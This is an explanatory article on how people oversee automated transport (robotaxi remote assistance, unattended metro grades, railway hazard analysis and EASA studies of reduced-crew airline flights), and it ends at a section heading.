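# Human oversight of automated passenger systems: how much is required, who provides it and whether it works

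## What human oversight of a passenger system consists of

Human oversight of an automated system is the work that people do, while the system runs, to keep it from causing harm and to put things right when it fails. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which checks how EU institutions handle personal data, starts its definition with the active involvement of at least one human operator. In passenger transport, the system might be a metro train with no driver, a self-driving taxi, an airliner's autopilot, an airport gate that compares a traveller's face with the passport photograph, or an airline's chatbot. People oversee all of these, but their jobs are quite different, and the common phrases for those jobs ("human in the loop", "remote operator", "supervision") obscure the differences.

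### The people behind one journey

Before a passenger gets into a robotaxi, a self-driving taxi with nobody at the wheel, somebody has checked that the car is fit for the road and put it into service. SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), the common vocabulary engineers use for self-driving vehicles, classes this work as "fleet operations", along with authorising trips, handling breakdowns and answering to the police on the vehicle's behalf.

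Software steers, brakes and accelerates the car, while people help from a distance and, when necessary, at the scene. In one of SAE International's examples, the car stops for an object in its lane that looks too large to drive over. A person in an operations centre looks through the car's cameras, recognises an empty bag and instructs the car to proceed. If another driver hits the car, the software pulls over and a different person takes charge remotely. Waymo, which ran more than 3,000 robotaxis in six American cities in February 2026, has an Event Response Team for such incidents. McNamara, the company's head of operations, described the team's work in a letter answering Senator Edward Markey's questions about remote staff (2026). Its members talk to the rider and the police, collect data for regulators and arrange for someone local to tow the car.

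At least four people were therefore involved in a driverless journey, and none of them watched it from start to finish. McNamara wrote that Waymo's remote staff do not continuously monitor a vehicle or a set of vehicles. They answer a request, which typically takes seconds, and return to a pool to wait for the next one.

### Four duties

The driver of an ordinary bus has four oversight duties: noticing a failure, deciding what to do, intervening, and looking after passengers. A driver who smells smoke decides to stop the bus, stops it, and gets the passengers off and away from the traffic. Automation divides these duties between software and people. When the robotaxi met the bag, software detected the problem, a person decided what to do, and software moved the car. After the collision, software detected the problem and stopped the car, and people handled the other duties.

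*Goal-setting Principles for Railway Health and Safety* (2024), from Britain's rail regulator, the Office of Rail and Road, sets out a division of the same duties for metro trains with no staff aboard. If an on-train fire alarm goes off, the system must alert the control centre and immediately display pictures from the relevant on-board cameras there. When a train reports a safety-critical fault, control centre staff decide how to respond. For example, they may take the train out of service at the next opportunity, or stop it at once and arrange for people to recover the passengers. Staff must also be able to speak to every carriage, and passengers in every carriage must be able to call them.

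The fourth duty, helping passengers in an emergency, is the easiest to forget because the vehicle can move without it. Klemenz and Norrenbrock, two rail consultants who favour unattended trains, write in *Automated Metros* (2014) that a driver or attendant does nothing for the safety of the system itself. They concede, however, that someone on board could significantly increase the safety of passengers by informing them and organising an evacuation. Where nobody is on board, passengers have to get themselves out, relying on information from the control centre.

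### In the loop, on the loop, on request

Engineers often describe a person's position by reference to a loop, meaning the cycle in which a system senses, decides and acts.

A person is in the loop when the system waits for them to act. For example, under the Office of Rail and Road's principles, an unstaffed metro train that brakes for a detected obstacle should continue only when an authorised, competent person allows it. That person must first record the probable cause of the stop, how staff resolved it, and that the train can safely continue.

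A person is on the loop when the system runs without waiting for them, but they watch it and can interrupt. The safety driver in a robotaxi under test and an airline pilot with the autopilot on are both on the loop. If the safety driver does nothing, the car keeps going even when it is about to hit something, whereas a train waiting for a person in the loop stays where it is.

A third arrangement is oversight on request, which Waymo compares to phoning a friend in *Fleet response* (2024). Waymo says the software sends a question to a person, carries on using the information it has while it waits, and resolves the situation without help in the vast majority of cases. The person does not watch the car and cannot veto its decisions.

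A car that asks for human help may have to wait for an answer. If it stops for a bag and stays there until someone clears it, it has a person in the loop, whatever the company calls the arrangement. Waymo had this problem during a power cut in December 2025. Its software can treat dead traffic lights as four-way stops, and its cars crossed more than 7,000 of them in a day, but they also sent a burst of requests for people to confirm the choice. The backlog delayed some answers, according to a company statement reproduced by Stanford's Center for Internet and Society.

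A second difficulty, which is harder to fix by adding staff, is that nobody receives a request about a failure the software has not detected. Axios' *Shooting chaos puts spotlight on Waymo's remote human operators* (2026) makes a similar point about a street emergency, that remote supervision reaches its limits when vehicles or the public need urgent intervention. A person on the loop could in principle see trouble that the software misses, but whether people who watch automation actually do so is an experimental question.

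People use "human in the loop" for all three arrangements, and companies are no more careful. The general counsel of the robotaxi company Zoox told Markey that its remote staff are not "in the loop" until the car's software sends them a request, which is oversight on request. But in the same paragraph of Nalevanko's letter (2026), the team also "monitors the robotaxis in our fleet", which sounds like a person on the loop. Finding out what the vehicle does when the person gives no input is usually more informative than any of these phrases.

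### Who the people are

An overseer is anyone assigned to supervise an automated system, whether on board, nearby or from a distance. Most overseers hold one of the more specific roles below. The table also includes contingency staff, who often supervise nothing and arrive only after the automation has stopped.

| Role | What the person does | Must they notice a failure unprompted? |
|---|---|---|
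| Monitor | Watches a system continuously and steps in when needed, like a safety driver | Yes, this is the whole job |
| Checker | Judges a single question or output that the system puts to them, like a border officer who looks at a doubtful face match | No |
| Remote assistant | Advises a driverless vehicle from a distance while its software keeps control of the driving | No |
| Remote driver | Steers, brakes or accelerates a vehicle from a distance | Yes, while driving |
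| Controller | Supervises a rail line from a control centre and can stop or release trains | In part; alarms and cameras direct their attention |
| Attendant | Travels on a train or vehicle without driving it | Often, for trouble on board |
| Contingency staff | Go to a vehicle, or wait near it, to recover it or help its passengers | No, someone sends them |

The same person can hold two of these roles in one shift. For example, a remote assistant acts as a checker when confirming that a traffic light is not working.

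The right-hand column uses SAE International's distinction between monitoring and receptivity. A receptive person can reliably turn their attention to a signal when it occurs, such as a telephone ringing, without having been watching for it. A remote assistant needs to be receptive, but a monitor must notice failures that trigger no alert, which is far more demanding over an eight-hour shift.

The boundary between a remote assistant and a remote driver has caused more argument. In SAE International's *SAE revises levels of driving automation* (2021), Barbara Wendling, who chaired the committee responsible for the SAE vocabulary, gave the example of a robotaxi stuck behind a double-parked vehicle that it can pass only by crossing a double yellow line into oncoming traffic. It is remote driving if a person in the operations centre steers the car round with a joystick, and remote assistance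 if the person sends instructions and the car carries out the manoeuvre itself.

Some companies combine remote assistance with limited remote driving. Tesla lets its remote staff take direct control as a last resort, at no more than 10 mph, according to Steakley's letter to Markey (2026). While they do so, they are remote drivers under SAE's definition. Interiano (2026) told the senator in *Aurora Responses to Request for Information* that Aurora, which runs driverless lorries, does not allow remote driving and that its staff can only advise.

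The safety engineer Philip Koopman argues in *Waymo Tap-Dances about Overseas Remote Drivers* that Waymo has remote human drivers "in a very real sense", even if they are not full teleoperators, and that if they are drivers, their qualifications matter. The disagreement is about what makes someone a driver. Under SAE's test, the driver is whoever does the steering, braking and watching in real time. But a remote assistant who mistakes something solid for an empty bag may send the car forward without touching a control. Waymo responds that the software checks each suggestion against what the car's sensors detect and can refuse it. This check is a real safeguard when the software can detect the hazard, but it is less reassuring when the software requested help because it could not interpret the scene.

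### Rail grades and driving levels

Rail engineers use Grades of Automation, or GoA, to describe how much of the work a machine has taken over. At GoA0 the driver runs the train on sight and is responsible for everything. At GoA1 the signalling system secures the route and keeps trains apart, but the driver still drives. At GoA2 the system accelerates and brakes, while a driver watches the track and deals with doors and emergencies. At GoA3 the train has no driver, but an attendant on board can take over doors and emergencies; London's Docklands Light Railway roughly fits this grade. At GoA4 the train needs no staff on board, and the system, people in the control centre, or both handle emergencies. In strict rail usage, "driverless" means GoA3 and "unattended" means GoA4, but newspapers use "driverless" for either. The grades summarise a longer list of which functions staff and equipment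 each perform.

SAE International defines six levels of driving automation for road vehicles. The level depends on which feature is switched on at the time, so one car can operate at several levels in a single trip. At Level 0 the driver does all the driving, though the car may give warnings or brake momentarily in an emergency. At Level 1 the system handles either steering or speed, and at Level 2 it handles both. At both levels the driver must keep watching the road and the system. Under the test in *Driving Automation Definitions*, a plain-language guide to the SAE terms, anyone who is expected to pay attention is still driving.

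From Level 3 upwards, the system does all the driving while it is on. The levels differ in what happens when it can no longer continue. At Level 3, a person must be ready to take over when the system sends an alert. Wendling insisted that the vehicle cannot hand over in the last second before a crash, and that it must handle anything urgent by itself and pass control to the person afterwards. At Level 4, the system also brings the vehicle to safety without help, but only within set conditions, such as a mapped city centre or fair weather. Level 5 has no such conditions. Robotaxis with remote assistants are Level 4. A robotaxi that depends on a remote driver to take over when it can't continue would be Level 3, even if only the passenger is inside.

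Both scales describe the role a person is supposed to play, not how well the person performs it. According to SAE, a driver who ignores the road while using adaptive cruise control still has the role of driver.

### What happens when the vehicle cannot go on

A Level 4 vehicle must be able to reach a minimal risk condition by itself. SAE International defines this as a stable, stopped condition that reduces the risk of a crash when a trip cannot or should not continue. Depending on the failure, the car may leave the motorway before stopping, return to its depot, or halt in its lane.

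The definition concerns crashes, so a car that has stopped in a live lane with a frightened passenger inside can satisfy it. The passenger still has to get home, so the fourth duty applies again. Motional, another robotaxi developer, leaves a vehicle in its minimal risk condition when remote staff cannot resolve the problem, and may then send field staff stationed nearby, according to Wempe's letter to Markey (2026).

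Stopping is even less of a solution on a railway, because passengers on a stalled train cannot step out onto a pavement. If they force the doors, they may walk into the path of another train or onto a live rail. The Office of Rail and Road therefore wants operators of unattended trains to have a timed evacuation plan ready for every part of the line, so that people are not left on a stationary train for long periods. The plan must work at least as well as having staff on board.

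None of this vocabulary settles how much human oversight a system should have, from the metro to the chatbot, or who should provide it. SAE International calls its levels descriptive rather than normative. The EDPS (2026), writing about automated decisions generally, holds that oversight should fit the context and be proportionate to the risk, with more formal and fail-safe arrangements where people's rights and freedoms are at high risk. That is sensible, but too general to determine how many controllers a metro line needs or how quickly someone must respond to a stranded robotaxi. It also leaves open whether the person responsible should be on board, nearby or on another continent, and whether they should answer to the company that built the system or the one that runs it.

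## How safety engineers decide which tasks stay with people

Railway engineers decide task by task whether a job stays with a person. In Britain, anyone planning a line at GoA2 or above must by law carry out a comprehensive risk assessment. The Office of Rail and Road wants the assessment to cover each basic function of running a train and establish how far a driver, an attendant or the system alone fulfils it. One of the key standards it names for this work is EN 50126, a European standard for specifying and demonstrating the reliability, availability, maintainability and safety of railway systems.

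Engineers first list the system's functions and identify the hazards. They then estimate the risk, assign each function to people or equipment, and demonstrate that the result is safe enough. The early steps are laborious but fairly uncontroversial, while the later ones need figures for human performance, and some of the figures in common use are supported by very little evidence.

### Listing the functions

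The list comes from BS EN 62267, a safety standard for automated urban railways. The table below condenses the version that the Office of Rail and Road reproduces and leaves out the two lowest grades.

| Function | GoA2 | GoA3 | GoA4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ensure a safe route, safe separation between trains and a safe speed | System | System | System |
| Control acceleration and braking | Staff | System | System |
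| Prevent collisions with obstacles and people | Staff | System | System |
| Control the doors, prevent injuries between cars or between platform and train, and ensure it is safe to start | Staff | Staff or system | System |
| Put the train into or out of service and supervise its status | Staff | Staff | System |
| Diagnose faults, detect fire, smoke and derailment, and handle emergencies | Staff | Staff | System, control centre staff, or both |

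At GoA3, an attendant still takes part in routine door operation. GoA4 removes the attendant, leaving emergency handling as the only function in the table that may stay with people.

The table assigns acceleration and braking on a GoA2 train to staff, even though the train drives itself once the driver has started it. This may be because, according to the table's key, a staff entry means that staff are responsible for the function and may use technical systems to perform it.

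A task listed under "system" can also involve a person. Under the regulator's principles for GoA4, doors that meet an obstruction must reopen. If they fail to close after a set number of attempts, the controller receives an alarm and the doors stay open until an authorised person resets them. Neither the software nor any person may start the train while the equipment still detects an obstruction.

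### Finding the hazards

Next, engineers ask how each function could cause harm. Foreste and Viacava (2025), in *Safety analysis for ATO functions*, did this for the automatic train operation (ATO) software of mainline trains at GoA3 and GoA4. For each output of the software, they asked what would happen if it came when it should not, failed to come, came early or late, or was wrong. They traced the effect from the function to the software module, then to the train and the rest of the railway.

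This method works upwards from the software, so it may miss hazards in tasks that the specification leaves out. Foreste and Viacava report that they could not fully analyse the coupling of trains, evacuation or communication with passengers, because the specification did not describe how the railway would carry them out. Evacuation and communication are part of emergency handling, which may stay with people at GoA4.

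Systems-theoretic process analysis, or STPA, treats an accident as a failure of control, which can happen even when every component works. The analyst draws a diagram of who or what gives each command and what feedback comes back, then asks when each command would be dangerous.

Tiusanen, Heikkilä and colleagues (2023), in *Safety analyses on the use of tram doors in GoA1 and GoA4 autonomy levels*, applied STPA to a conventional tram and to an imagined tram with no staff on board. They worked at the Finnish research institute VTT, with a door manufacturer and a tram builder. They first listed the losses to prevent, which were death or injury and disruption to the service. From these they derived hazards, such as doors trapping a person, opening while the tram moves, or failing to open in an emergency. They then restated each hazard as a safety constraint, such as the rule that doors must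 not close on a person.

They then went through the commands. According to the STPA handbook that they followed, a command can be unsafe in four ways:

- Nobody gives it when the situation requires it.
- Somebody gives it when it is dangerous.
- It comes too early, too late or in the wrong order.
- It stops too soon or lasts too long.

Suppose the driver enables the left-hand doors at a stop where they should stay closed. Passengers can then step out into the road or onto the tracks. The driver may have pressed the button by accident, forgotten which side the platform is on, or not realised that the platform was out of use. The button, the wiring and the doors all worked as designed, so a search for broken components would miss this hazard.

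Without a driver, software must determine whether the doors can open, and it needs a measurement of the tram's position accurate enough to line up every door with the platform. The diagrams also showed that the driver does more than press buttons. The driver watches the doors close, can intervene, and can notice loose objects on the platform. When a passenger with reduced mobility presses a special button to open a door, the driver closes it only after confirming that the passenger has moved to a safe distance. If another vehicle hits a door, a driver can stop the tram, whereas the door system at GoA4 may not detect the damage and the tram may carry on until a passenger raises the alarm.

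Tiusanen and colleagues found that many parts of the door system were already suitable for a tram without staff. They wanted extra sensors to detect very thin trapped objects, such as a belt or a dog's leash, and noted that the technology exists. But they concluded that nobody can develop sensors for every situation that arises around the doors. One of their suggestions was an alarm button that passengers could press, without fear of a penalty, to reach the remote control centre. Passengers would then do some of the watching that a driver does now.

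No GoA4 tram existed for them to study, so their diagram of one rests on the assumptions of the experts who took part. They also did not estimate the risks. Their work is a good inventory of what a tram driver does at the doors, but it cannot show whether a tram without a driver would be safe enough.

Engineers can combine STPA with older methods that follow a chain of failures. *Risk Assessment for Remote Operation of Level 4 Automated Driving Systems* (Ma, Correa Jullian and colleagues, 2024) applies STPA to driverless passenger fleets alongside fault trees, which show the combinations of failures that could produce an event, and event sequence diagrams, which show what could follow it. The paper identifies 20 hazard scenarios involving the vehicles, the operations centre and the maintenance centre, and stresses the need for reliable communication between the vehicles and their remote overseers.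 Its ranking of the scenarios is qualitative, so it helps an operator decide what to fix first but does not give the probability of an accident.

### Estimating the risk

For each hazard, Foreste and Viacava took the worst credible accident and set a tolerable failure rate for the function that could cause it. Under EU rules on railway risk assessment, a technical failure that could directly kill many people may happen no more than once in a billion hours, or about once in 114,000 years for a train that never stopped running. The limit is once in ten million hours for a failure that could directly kill someone but would affect only a very small number of people.

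A function can be allowed to fail more often than this if something else can keep the failure from causing an accident. Foreste and Viacava call these safeguards barriers. A technical barrier might be a separate protection system that brakes a speeding train. A physical barrier is a circumstance that must be present for anyone to get hurt. For example, a train that stops without its holding brake will roll only if the track slopes. Human barriers are people who can step in.

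Barriers can greatly increase the software failure rate that engineers accept. After allowing for them, Foreste and Viacava still required the software that starts the door-opening sequence to fail no more than once in a billion hours. For the software that monitors the fire alarm, they accepted once in 100,000 hours, a rate 10,000 times higher. The barriers they list against fire include flame-resistant materials, rescue plans and passengers who notice the fire themselves.

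If an established code of practice fully controls a hazard, engineers can apply it instead of working out a rate. However, Foreste and Viacava point out that these codes assume there is a driver.

European guidance gives the driver ten seconds to acknowledge a passenger alarm, after which the train brakes automatically. This is reasonable when there is a driver, who can override the braking or set off again. With nobody in the cab, the alarm might go to the control centre instead, but the train may have no connection. If the train then brakes by default, it could stop in a tunnel with a fire on board. Foreste and Viacava leave open whether legislators can amend the rule.

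### Assigning each function

Once engineers know the hazards and the tolerable rates, they can leave a function with staff, give it to equipment, or give it to equipment with a person behind it as a barrier. The last option lets them buy cheaper equipment, but that equipment may not be good enough without the person.

The designers of the software that drives the train had assumed that it needed only the lowest and least expensive safety rating, partly so that it would remain compatible with GoA2 trains, which have a driver. Foreste and Viacava could not confirm that this rating was adequate at GoA3 and GoA4. They proposed documenting overlooked barriers, adding new independent ones, or having a different software module supervise the hazardous outputs.

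The safety engineers considered the task, the working conditions and the person's stress when deciding how far to rely on a human barrier, which is an action by a person that helps prevent an accident. Each barrier then becomes a requirement that the railway has to meet. For example, at GoA4 (unattended train operation), a member of staff must check that a train is empty before it goes to the depot. If nobody is available, the train must have cameras to check this.

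The engineers also count on passengers. They treat passengers who notice a fire as a human barrier, provided that noticing and reporting it is an "intuitive task with clear rules and good training". To meet that condition, they propose pictograms, placards and safety manuals in the seats, as on an aeroplane. These would probably help, but passengers who haven't read the manual can hardly be called well trained.

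Foreste and Viacava also assume that every barrier is fully independent of the software it backs up, which is difficult to achieve when the barrier is a person.

### A worked example of independence

Suppose that the doors on a hypothetical metro line close 1,000,000 times a year and trap a person or an object in 1 of every 10,000 closings, which makes 100 trappings a year. If a detector misses 1 in 1,000 of these, one trapping goes undetected every ten years on average.

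Now add a person who looks at the doors before each departure and misses 1 trapping in 10. If this person's mistakes have nothing to do with the detector's, the two rates multiply:

100 × 0.001 × 0.1 = 0.01 undetected trappings a year, or one in a century.

If the operator's target is no more than 0.02 a year, the detector fails it alone and passes with the person's help.

But suppose that the detector and the person use the same camera. Rain on the lens, glare or a pillar could hide a coat strap from both of them. The person matters only when the detector misses a trapping, and the trappings it misses are now disproportionately hard to see. The engineer therefore needs the person's miss rate for those trappings, which is likely to be higher than 1 in 10.

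Nuclear engineers have a rough way of adjusting for the dependence between one human error and the next. Swain and Guttmann's *Handbook of human-reliability analysis with emphasis on nuclear power plant applications* (1983) contains the Technique for Human Error Rate Prediction (THERP), which defines five levels of dependence between a task an operator has failed and the next one they attempt. *Updating the Dependency Equations Proposed in THERP Using Experimental Data* (Yang and Park, 2026) reproduces the formulas. If the chance of failing the second task on its own is p, moderate dependence raises that chance to (1 + 6p)/7. In effect, the formula treats one case in seven as certain to fail and leaves the chance of failure at p in the other six.

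With p at 0.1, the person now misses about 0.23 (1.6/7) of the trappings that the detector missed. That leaves about 0.023 undetected trappings a year, which is over the target. The table gives the result at each level.

| Dependence | Formula | Share the person misses after the detector has failed | Undetected trappings a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | p | 0.10 | 0.010 |
| Low | (1 + 19p)/20 | 0.145 | 0.0145 |
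| Moderate | (1 + 6p)/7 | 0.23 | 0.023 |
| High | (1 + p)/2 | 0.55 | 0.055 |
| Complete | 1 | 1.00 | 0.10 |

Whether the person is a sufficient safeguard depends on the engineer's judgement of independence. Engineers can therefore disagree about the same arrangement, because they can approve it if they rate the dependence as low but must reject it if they rate it as moderate.

Engineers can also use the formula to decide where to spend money. Here, a second camera that gave the person a fully independent view of the doors would help more than training. Without the training, the camera would lower the total from 0.023 under moderate dependence to 0.010. Training that made the person ten times better, so that they missed only 1 trapping in 100, would lower it only to about 0.015.

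There is little reason to trust these figures to the third decimal place. The formula is borrowed from another field, where it applies to two human tasks rather than to a machine and a person. According to Yang and Park, the handbook also had no documented technical basis for the degrees of dependence it assigned, and it recommended revising them when data became available. Analysts have used them unchanged for over four decades.

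Yang and Park have begun to estimate the values from experiments, using student operators on a simplified nuclear simulator. Their estimates for the eight pairs of actions that they tabulate range from 20% to 100%, compared with a weight of about 14% for moderate dependence. The estimates are probably biased upwards, because each pair had only 12 to 16 trials and all eight pairs include at least one trial in which both actions failed. Yang and Park call the analysis preliminary. In the door example, the verdict changes at a weight of about 11%, and data of this kind cannot establish whether the weight for a shared camera is above or below that.

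The person's miss rate of 1 in 10 is also invented. Experiments discussed later measure how often people actually miss the failures of a system they are watching.

The example also assumes that somebody looks at every closing, as a driver or an attendant might. Under the Office of Rail and Road's principles for GoA4, the controller gets an alarm when the doors repeatedly fail to close, and sees camera pictures when an emergency alarm goes off. A leash that the detector misses triggers neither alarm. Unless a passenger raises the alarm, the controller has no reason to look, and the line again has 0.1 undetected trappings a year. Moving a person from the train to the control centre can therefore remove a barrier even if the number of staff stays the same.

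### Showing that the replacement is "at least as good"

Demonstrating safety starts with checking that the safeguards described on paper exist. Several of the barriers in Foreste and Viacava's analysis are only proposals, including the passenger's control for stopping the train at a safe place in a fire. Foreste and Viacava ask the design team to confirm that each barrier is feasible. They have reason to ask, because an earlier project identified some of the same hazards but passed the list to the designers with little further discussion, and some of those problems remained in the later version of the specification.

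The operator must then show that the whole arrangement is safe enough by comparing it with a benchmark. In the door example, the benchmark was a fixed target. The Office of Rail and Road instead compares a technical system with the person it replaces, and says the system's safety performance should be "at least as good".

These two tests can give different answers. To remove the person from the doors and still meet the target of 0.02, the metro would need a detector that missed no more than 1 trapping in 5,000. To be at least as good as the existing detector with an independent person, the new one could miss no more than 1 in 10,000. But if the person and the existing detector shared a camera, with moderate dependence between their failures, a detector that missed about 1 in 4,400 would match them. A less reliable arrangement is easier to replace, so an operator that has never measured its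 staff's performance does not know which of these detectors to buy.

An operator could at least collect the figures for doors. Collecting them is much harder for the things drivers notice without being told to look. The regulator's examples are track defects, infrastructure failures, severe weather and the behaviour of people on the train. A driver who feels a rough patch of track may report it, which creates a record. There is probably no record when a driver slows down because a group on the platform looks unsteady, or when a driver fails to notice a defect. Without records of both what drivers notice and what they miss, nobody can calculate a rate for the machine to match. Proposals to leave one pilot alone at the controls of an airliner raise the same difficulty.

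The regulator suggests on-train detection systems, or cameras at critical locations, as substitutes. Its principles also include explicit rules for some of what a driver would notice in passing. If unattended service has stopped for more than 24 hours, the operator must run a train without unattended passengers along the entire line to check for obstacles before reopening. The system must also detect slippery rails and alert the controller. Such rules are a sensible approach, but they cover only the conditions that someone anticipated.

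Human performance can also be a lower standard than regulators would like for machines. In the Office of Rail and Road's *Responses to ORR's January 2022 consultation on draft Goal Setting Principles*, RSSB, the British rail industry's safety and standards body, objected that one draft requirement, on a page dealing with derailment and obstacles, was more than the driver of a GoA1 train could achieve. It suggested adding "where reasonably practicable". The final principles attach such a qualification to obstacle detection.

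RSSB also warned that trackside sensors for fallen objects often give false alarms, perhaps because of a pigeon, and that this unreliability affects safety as well as punctuality. In the door example, a detector that wrongly reacted to 1 in 1,000 harmless closings would produce about 1,000 false alarms a year, compared with 100 real trappings, and a person would have to deal with any that persisted.

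That person may not be well placed to do so. ASLEF, the train drivers' union, told the Office of Rail and Road that faults, blind spots and obstructions can spoil camera pictures of the platform edge. It wanted an authorised person to go and inspect the cause of an alarm. The final principles require someone authorised and competent, but do not require that person to go to the train. ASLEF has an interest in keeping its members on board, though its point about cameras also decided the door example.

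The union was also worried about the pressure on control staff, who would have to respond to incidents, operate trains remotely and assess problems on the network. Engineers who compare one function at a time could easily miss this pressure. The door detector might be as good as the driver at finding trapped coats, and the obstacle detector as good at detecting branches, while both send doubtful cases to the same controller. The Office of Rail and Road states its test in two ways. One applies to functions that technical systems take over from people, and the other requires the digital system "as a whole" to match a railway with human drivers and controllers. The whole-system version is the better test of whether passengers are as safe as before. It is also much harder to demonstrate in writing that a system passes it, because the operator has to show what happens in the control room when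 several trains need help at once.

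## Testing whether a crew member can be removed: airline pilots

European rules require two pilots on commercial flights in any aeroplane with more than nine passenger seats, and in any turbojet. An airline may use a single pilot only in certain turboprops and under certain conditions. In 2017, Airbus and Dassault asked the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) to look into flying with fewer pilots, according to Forbes BiH's *Da li će putnički avioni sa jednim pilotom postati stvarnost*, a Bosnian overview of the debate.

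Like the "at least as good" test for trains, EASA's condition requires one pilot plus new technology to be as safe as two pilots are now. The agency commissioned a study to find out whether anyone could show this.

### The two proposals

In the proposed extended minimum-crew operations, two pilots would take off and land together, but during the cruise one would sleep while the other flew alone. The solo stretches would last 120 to 150 minutes. Pilots can already take a "controlled rest" of up to 45 minutes in the cockpit, followed by 20 minutes to wake up properly. On some long flights, airlines carry extra pilots so that two can stay at the controls while a colleague sleeps. The proposal would reduce the number of pilots those flights need.

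In single-pilot operations, the more distant proposal, one person would fly the aircraft from departure to arrival, perhaps with help from the ground. EASA has received applications to redesign conventional aircraft for this. *Report on the preliminary safety risk identification for SiPOs* (Rutten, Roelen and van Droogenbroeck, 2025) treats single-pilot operations separately. The main results concern the first proposal.

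### How the researchers tested it

The Royal Netherlands Aerospace Centre led the study, working with the German Aerospace Centre and others on a budget of 930,000 euros, according to EASA's *Extended Minimum Crew Operations and Single Pilot Operations Safety Risk Assessment Framework*. *Final Report on Risk Assessment for eMCOs and SiPOs* (Rutten, Zon and Roelen, 2025) summarises the results. The researchers first described how two pilots handle a flight today. They then asked what would change if one pilot were asleep in each of about two dozen situations, from a routine radio call to a hijacking. They drew on earlier research, industry interviews, a large survey of pilots and two simulator experiments.

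The manufacturers did not give the researchers details of the systems that would support the lone pilot. For many of the situations, the researchers could therefore say what such a system would have to do, but not whether it would work.

### Alone when something goes wrong

In *Nominal and Failure Condition Simulator Studies*, Rutten, Niedermeier and Buch (2025) put nine crews in an Airbus A350 simulator. Each crew flew two scenarios, and in both the captain had left the cockpit when the trouble began. In one, a passenger fell ill, seemed to recover and then became critical, while bad weather closed Lisbon, the most obvious place to land. In the other, two hydraulic systems failed one after the other.

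The co-pilots rated the mental demand of the period before the captain resumed duty on a scale from 0 to 10. The median was 3.0 with the ill passenger and 7.9 with the hydraulic failures. Ratings for the hydraulic failures ranged from 0 to 10, with two co-pilots at each extreme. All nine switched off the correct pumps. One accidentally disconnected the autopilot and noticed only because this set off another warning.

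Several pilots credited the aircraft for how well they coped. The A350's autopilot kept working after both failures, and one captain said the same problem would have been "really hard" in an A330 or A340.

The crews had more trouble choosing where to land. In 8 of the 18 runs, the co-pilot began a diversion without waiting for the captain to return to duty, and in four of those runs the crew later changed the destination. One co-pilot had headed for Lisbon after overlooking the notice that the airport had closed, and realised the mistake while explaining the decision to the captain. Another crew switched to an airport with a longer runway and better weather, though their first choice was not necessarily wrong. The experiment had no runs in which both pilots were present from the start, so it cannot show how many of these choices a full crew would also have made.

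The lone pilot must also decide when to ask for help, because the sleeping pilot, like a robotaxi's remote assistant, can't help until called. In the scenario with the ill passenger, four co-pilots called the captain back early, while five waited until a doctor asked for an immediate landing. Pilots said afterwards that they would hesitate to wake a colleague, especially a captain, without a good reason. They also feared that airlines might one day plan flights that depended on the rest periods, so that waking someone early could force the aircraft to divert.

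### Waking up

People who have just woken are often groggy and think less clearly, a state called sleep inertia. Earlier research suggests it can last up to 35 minutes. The procedure in the A350 experiment therefore barred the returning captain from acting or joining in decisions for 15 minutes, but captains broke this rule in 11 of the 18 runs.

The pilots had not slept, having spent the time in a briefing room or coffee bar, so they had less reason to wait than a groggy pilot would. But the final report warns that people judge their own sleep inertia poorly and may overestimate what they can do. A safeguard that depends on a captain waiting during an emergency therefore looks weak whether or not the captain has slept.

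Rutten, Fischer and colleagues (2025), in *Ancillary Report on Task 4 “Duration of sleep inertia” and Task 6*, let pilots sleep in an Airbus A320 simulator. They had planned to test ten crews in two conditions each, but recruited only five and tested each once. For three crews, an unexpected airport closure led the captain to wake the first officer, and an engine caught fire three minutes after the closure. The other two crews completed the rest period and faced the same fire 40 minutes later.

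The woken crews pressed the fire button after 1.0 minute on average, compared with 0.9 minutes for the rested crews. They released the second extinguisher after 2.0 minutes, compared with 1.8. They took much longer to clear the warning, 6.1 minutes compared with 2.3, mainly because one of them needed 11 minutes. Clearing the warning is not urgent, however. In one of the three woken crews, the first officer did not feel fit to act, and the captain did both jobs.

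These times are reassuring about one kind of emergency, but they come from very few people. The researchers have sleep recordings for only two of the woken pilots, and both woke from the lightest stage of sleep, so the results provide little evidence about people woken from deep sleep.

A sudden loss of cabin pressure would leave far less time. At 35,000 feet, a person typically has 15 to 30 seconds before they can no longer act effectively. In that time, the sleeping pilot would have to wake, understand what had happened and put on an oxygen mask.

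### Staying awake

The pilot who stays at the controls may become tired too. Four of the five captains in the A320 experiment reported high fatigue while flying alone, and several pilots thought they had briefly fallen asleep. But the participants had arrived at three in the morning after an average of 3.6 hours' sleep and were not allowed coffee or food. Those conditions could have caused the fatigue, so the experiment cannot isolate the effect of being alone. Research on vigilance is a better guide to how well people watch automation.

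The lone pilot must also stay strapped in for up to two and a half hours, but healthy pilots go to the toilet a little more than every two hours on average. If the pilot cannot wait, the only person left to take the controls is a colleague who may still be half asleep.

### Why rare incapacitation matters

The final report puts the probability of sudden and complete incapacitation among commercial pilots aged 55 to 65 at about one in a million, but does not give a unit. Suppose it means one in a million per hour of flying.

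A pilot who flew 700 hours a year between those ages would fly 7,000 hours and have a 0.7% chance of such an event, or about 1 in 140. Most pilots would never experience it. Now suppose that airlines operated a million long-haul flights a year, each with two solo stretches of two and a half hours:

1,000,000 flights × 5 solo hours × 0.000001 = 5 incapacitations a year with nobody else at the controls.

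Counting per flight instead of per hour brings the total below one a year. It should also be lower if younger pilots are incapacitated less often. Periodic medical examinations would not remove the problem, because they cannot predict more than half of all incapacitations.

If one of two pilots in the cockpit is incapacitated, the other takes over. An older simulation study cited in the final report found that colleagues took 30 seconds to 4 minutes to detect even a subtle incapacitation, 90 seconds on average. If a pilot were alone in the cockpit and a member of the cabin crew looked in every 15 minutes, the average delay would be seven and a half minutes. The resting pilot would then have to wake up and reach the controls. The autopilot would probably keep the aircraft stable in the meantime, unless something else went wrong. A cargo flight may have no cabin crew to make these checks.

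In single-pilot operations, there would be no second pilot to wake if the pilot collapsed. A system would have to detect the collapse, keep the pilot's body from interfering with the controls, and land the aircraft. If pilots collapsed once in a million hours, the system could fail in no more than one of every 1,000 collapses and still meet the EU railway limit for the gravest technical failures, which is once in a billion hours.

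Detecting incapacitation is already difficult. A colleague can notice sweating, a change in skin colour or a strange instruction, and can ask the pilot what is wrong. Eye-tracking cameras may not work well with sunglasses or in poor light. Software that looks for illogical inputs has few inputs to check during the cruise, when a healthy pilot may not touch anything for long periods. The researchers found no single instrument that could measure every form of incapacitation. The one-in-a-million figure also excludes partial incapacitation, such as drowsiness. Of the types of incapacitation, pilots in the survey mentioned fatigue most, and many had fallen asleep in the cockpit or seen a colleague do so.

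### What else the second pilot does

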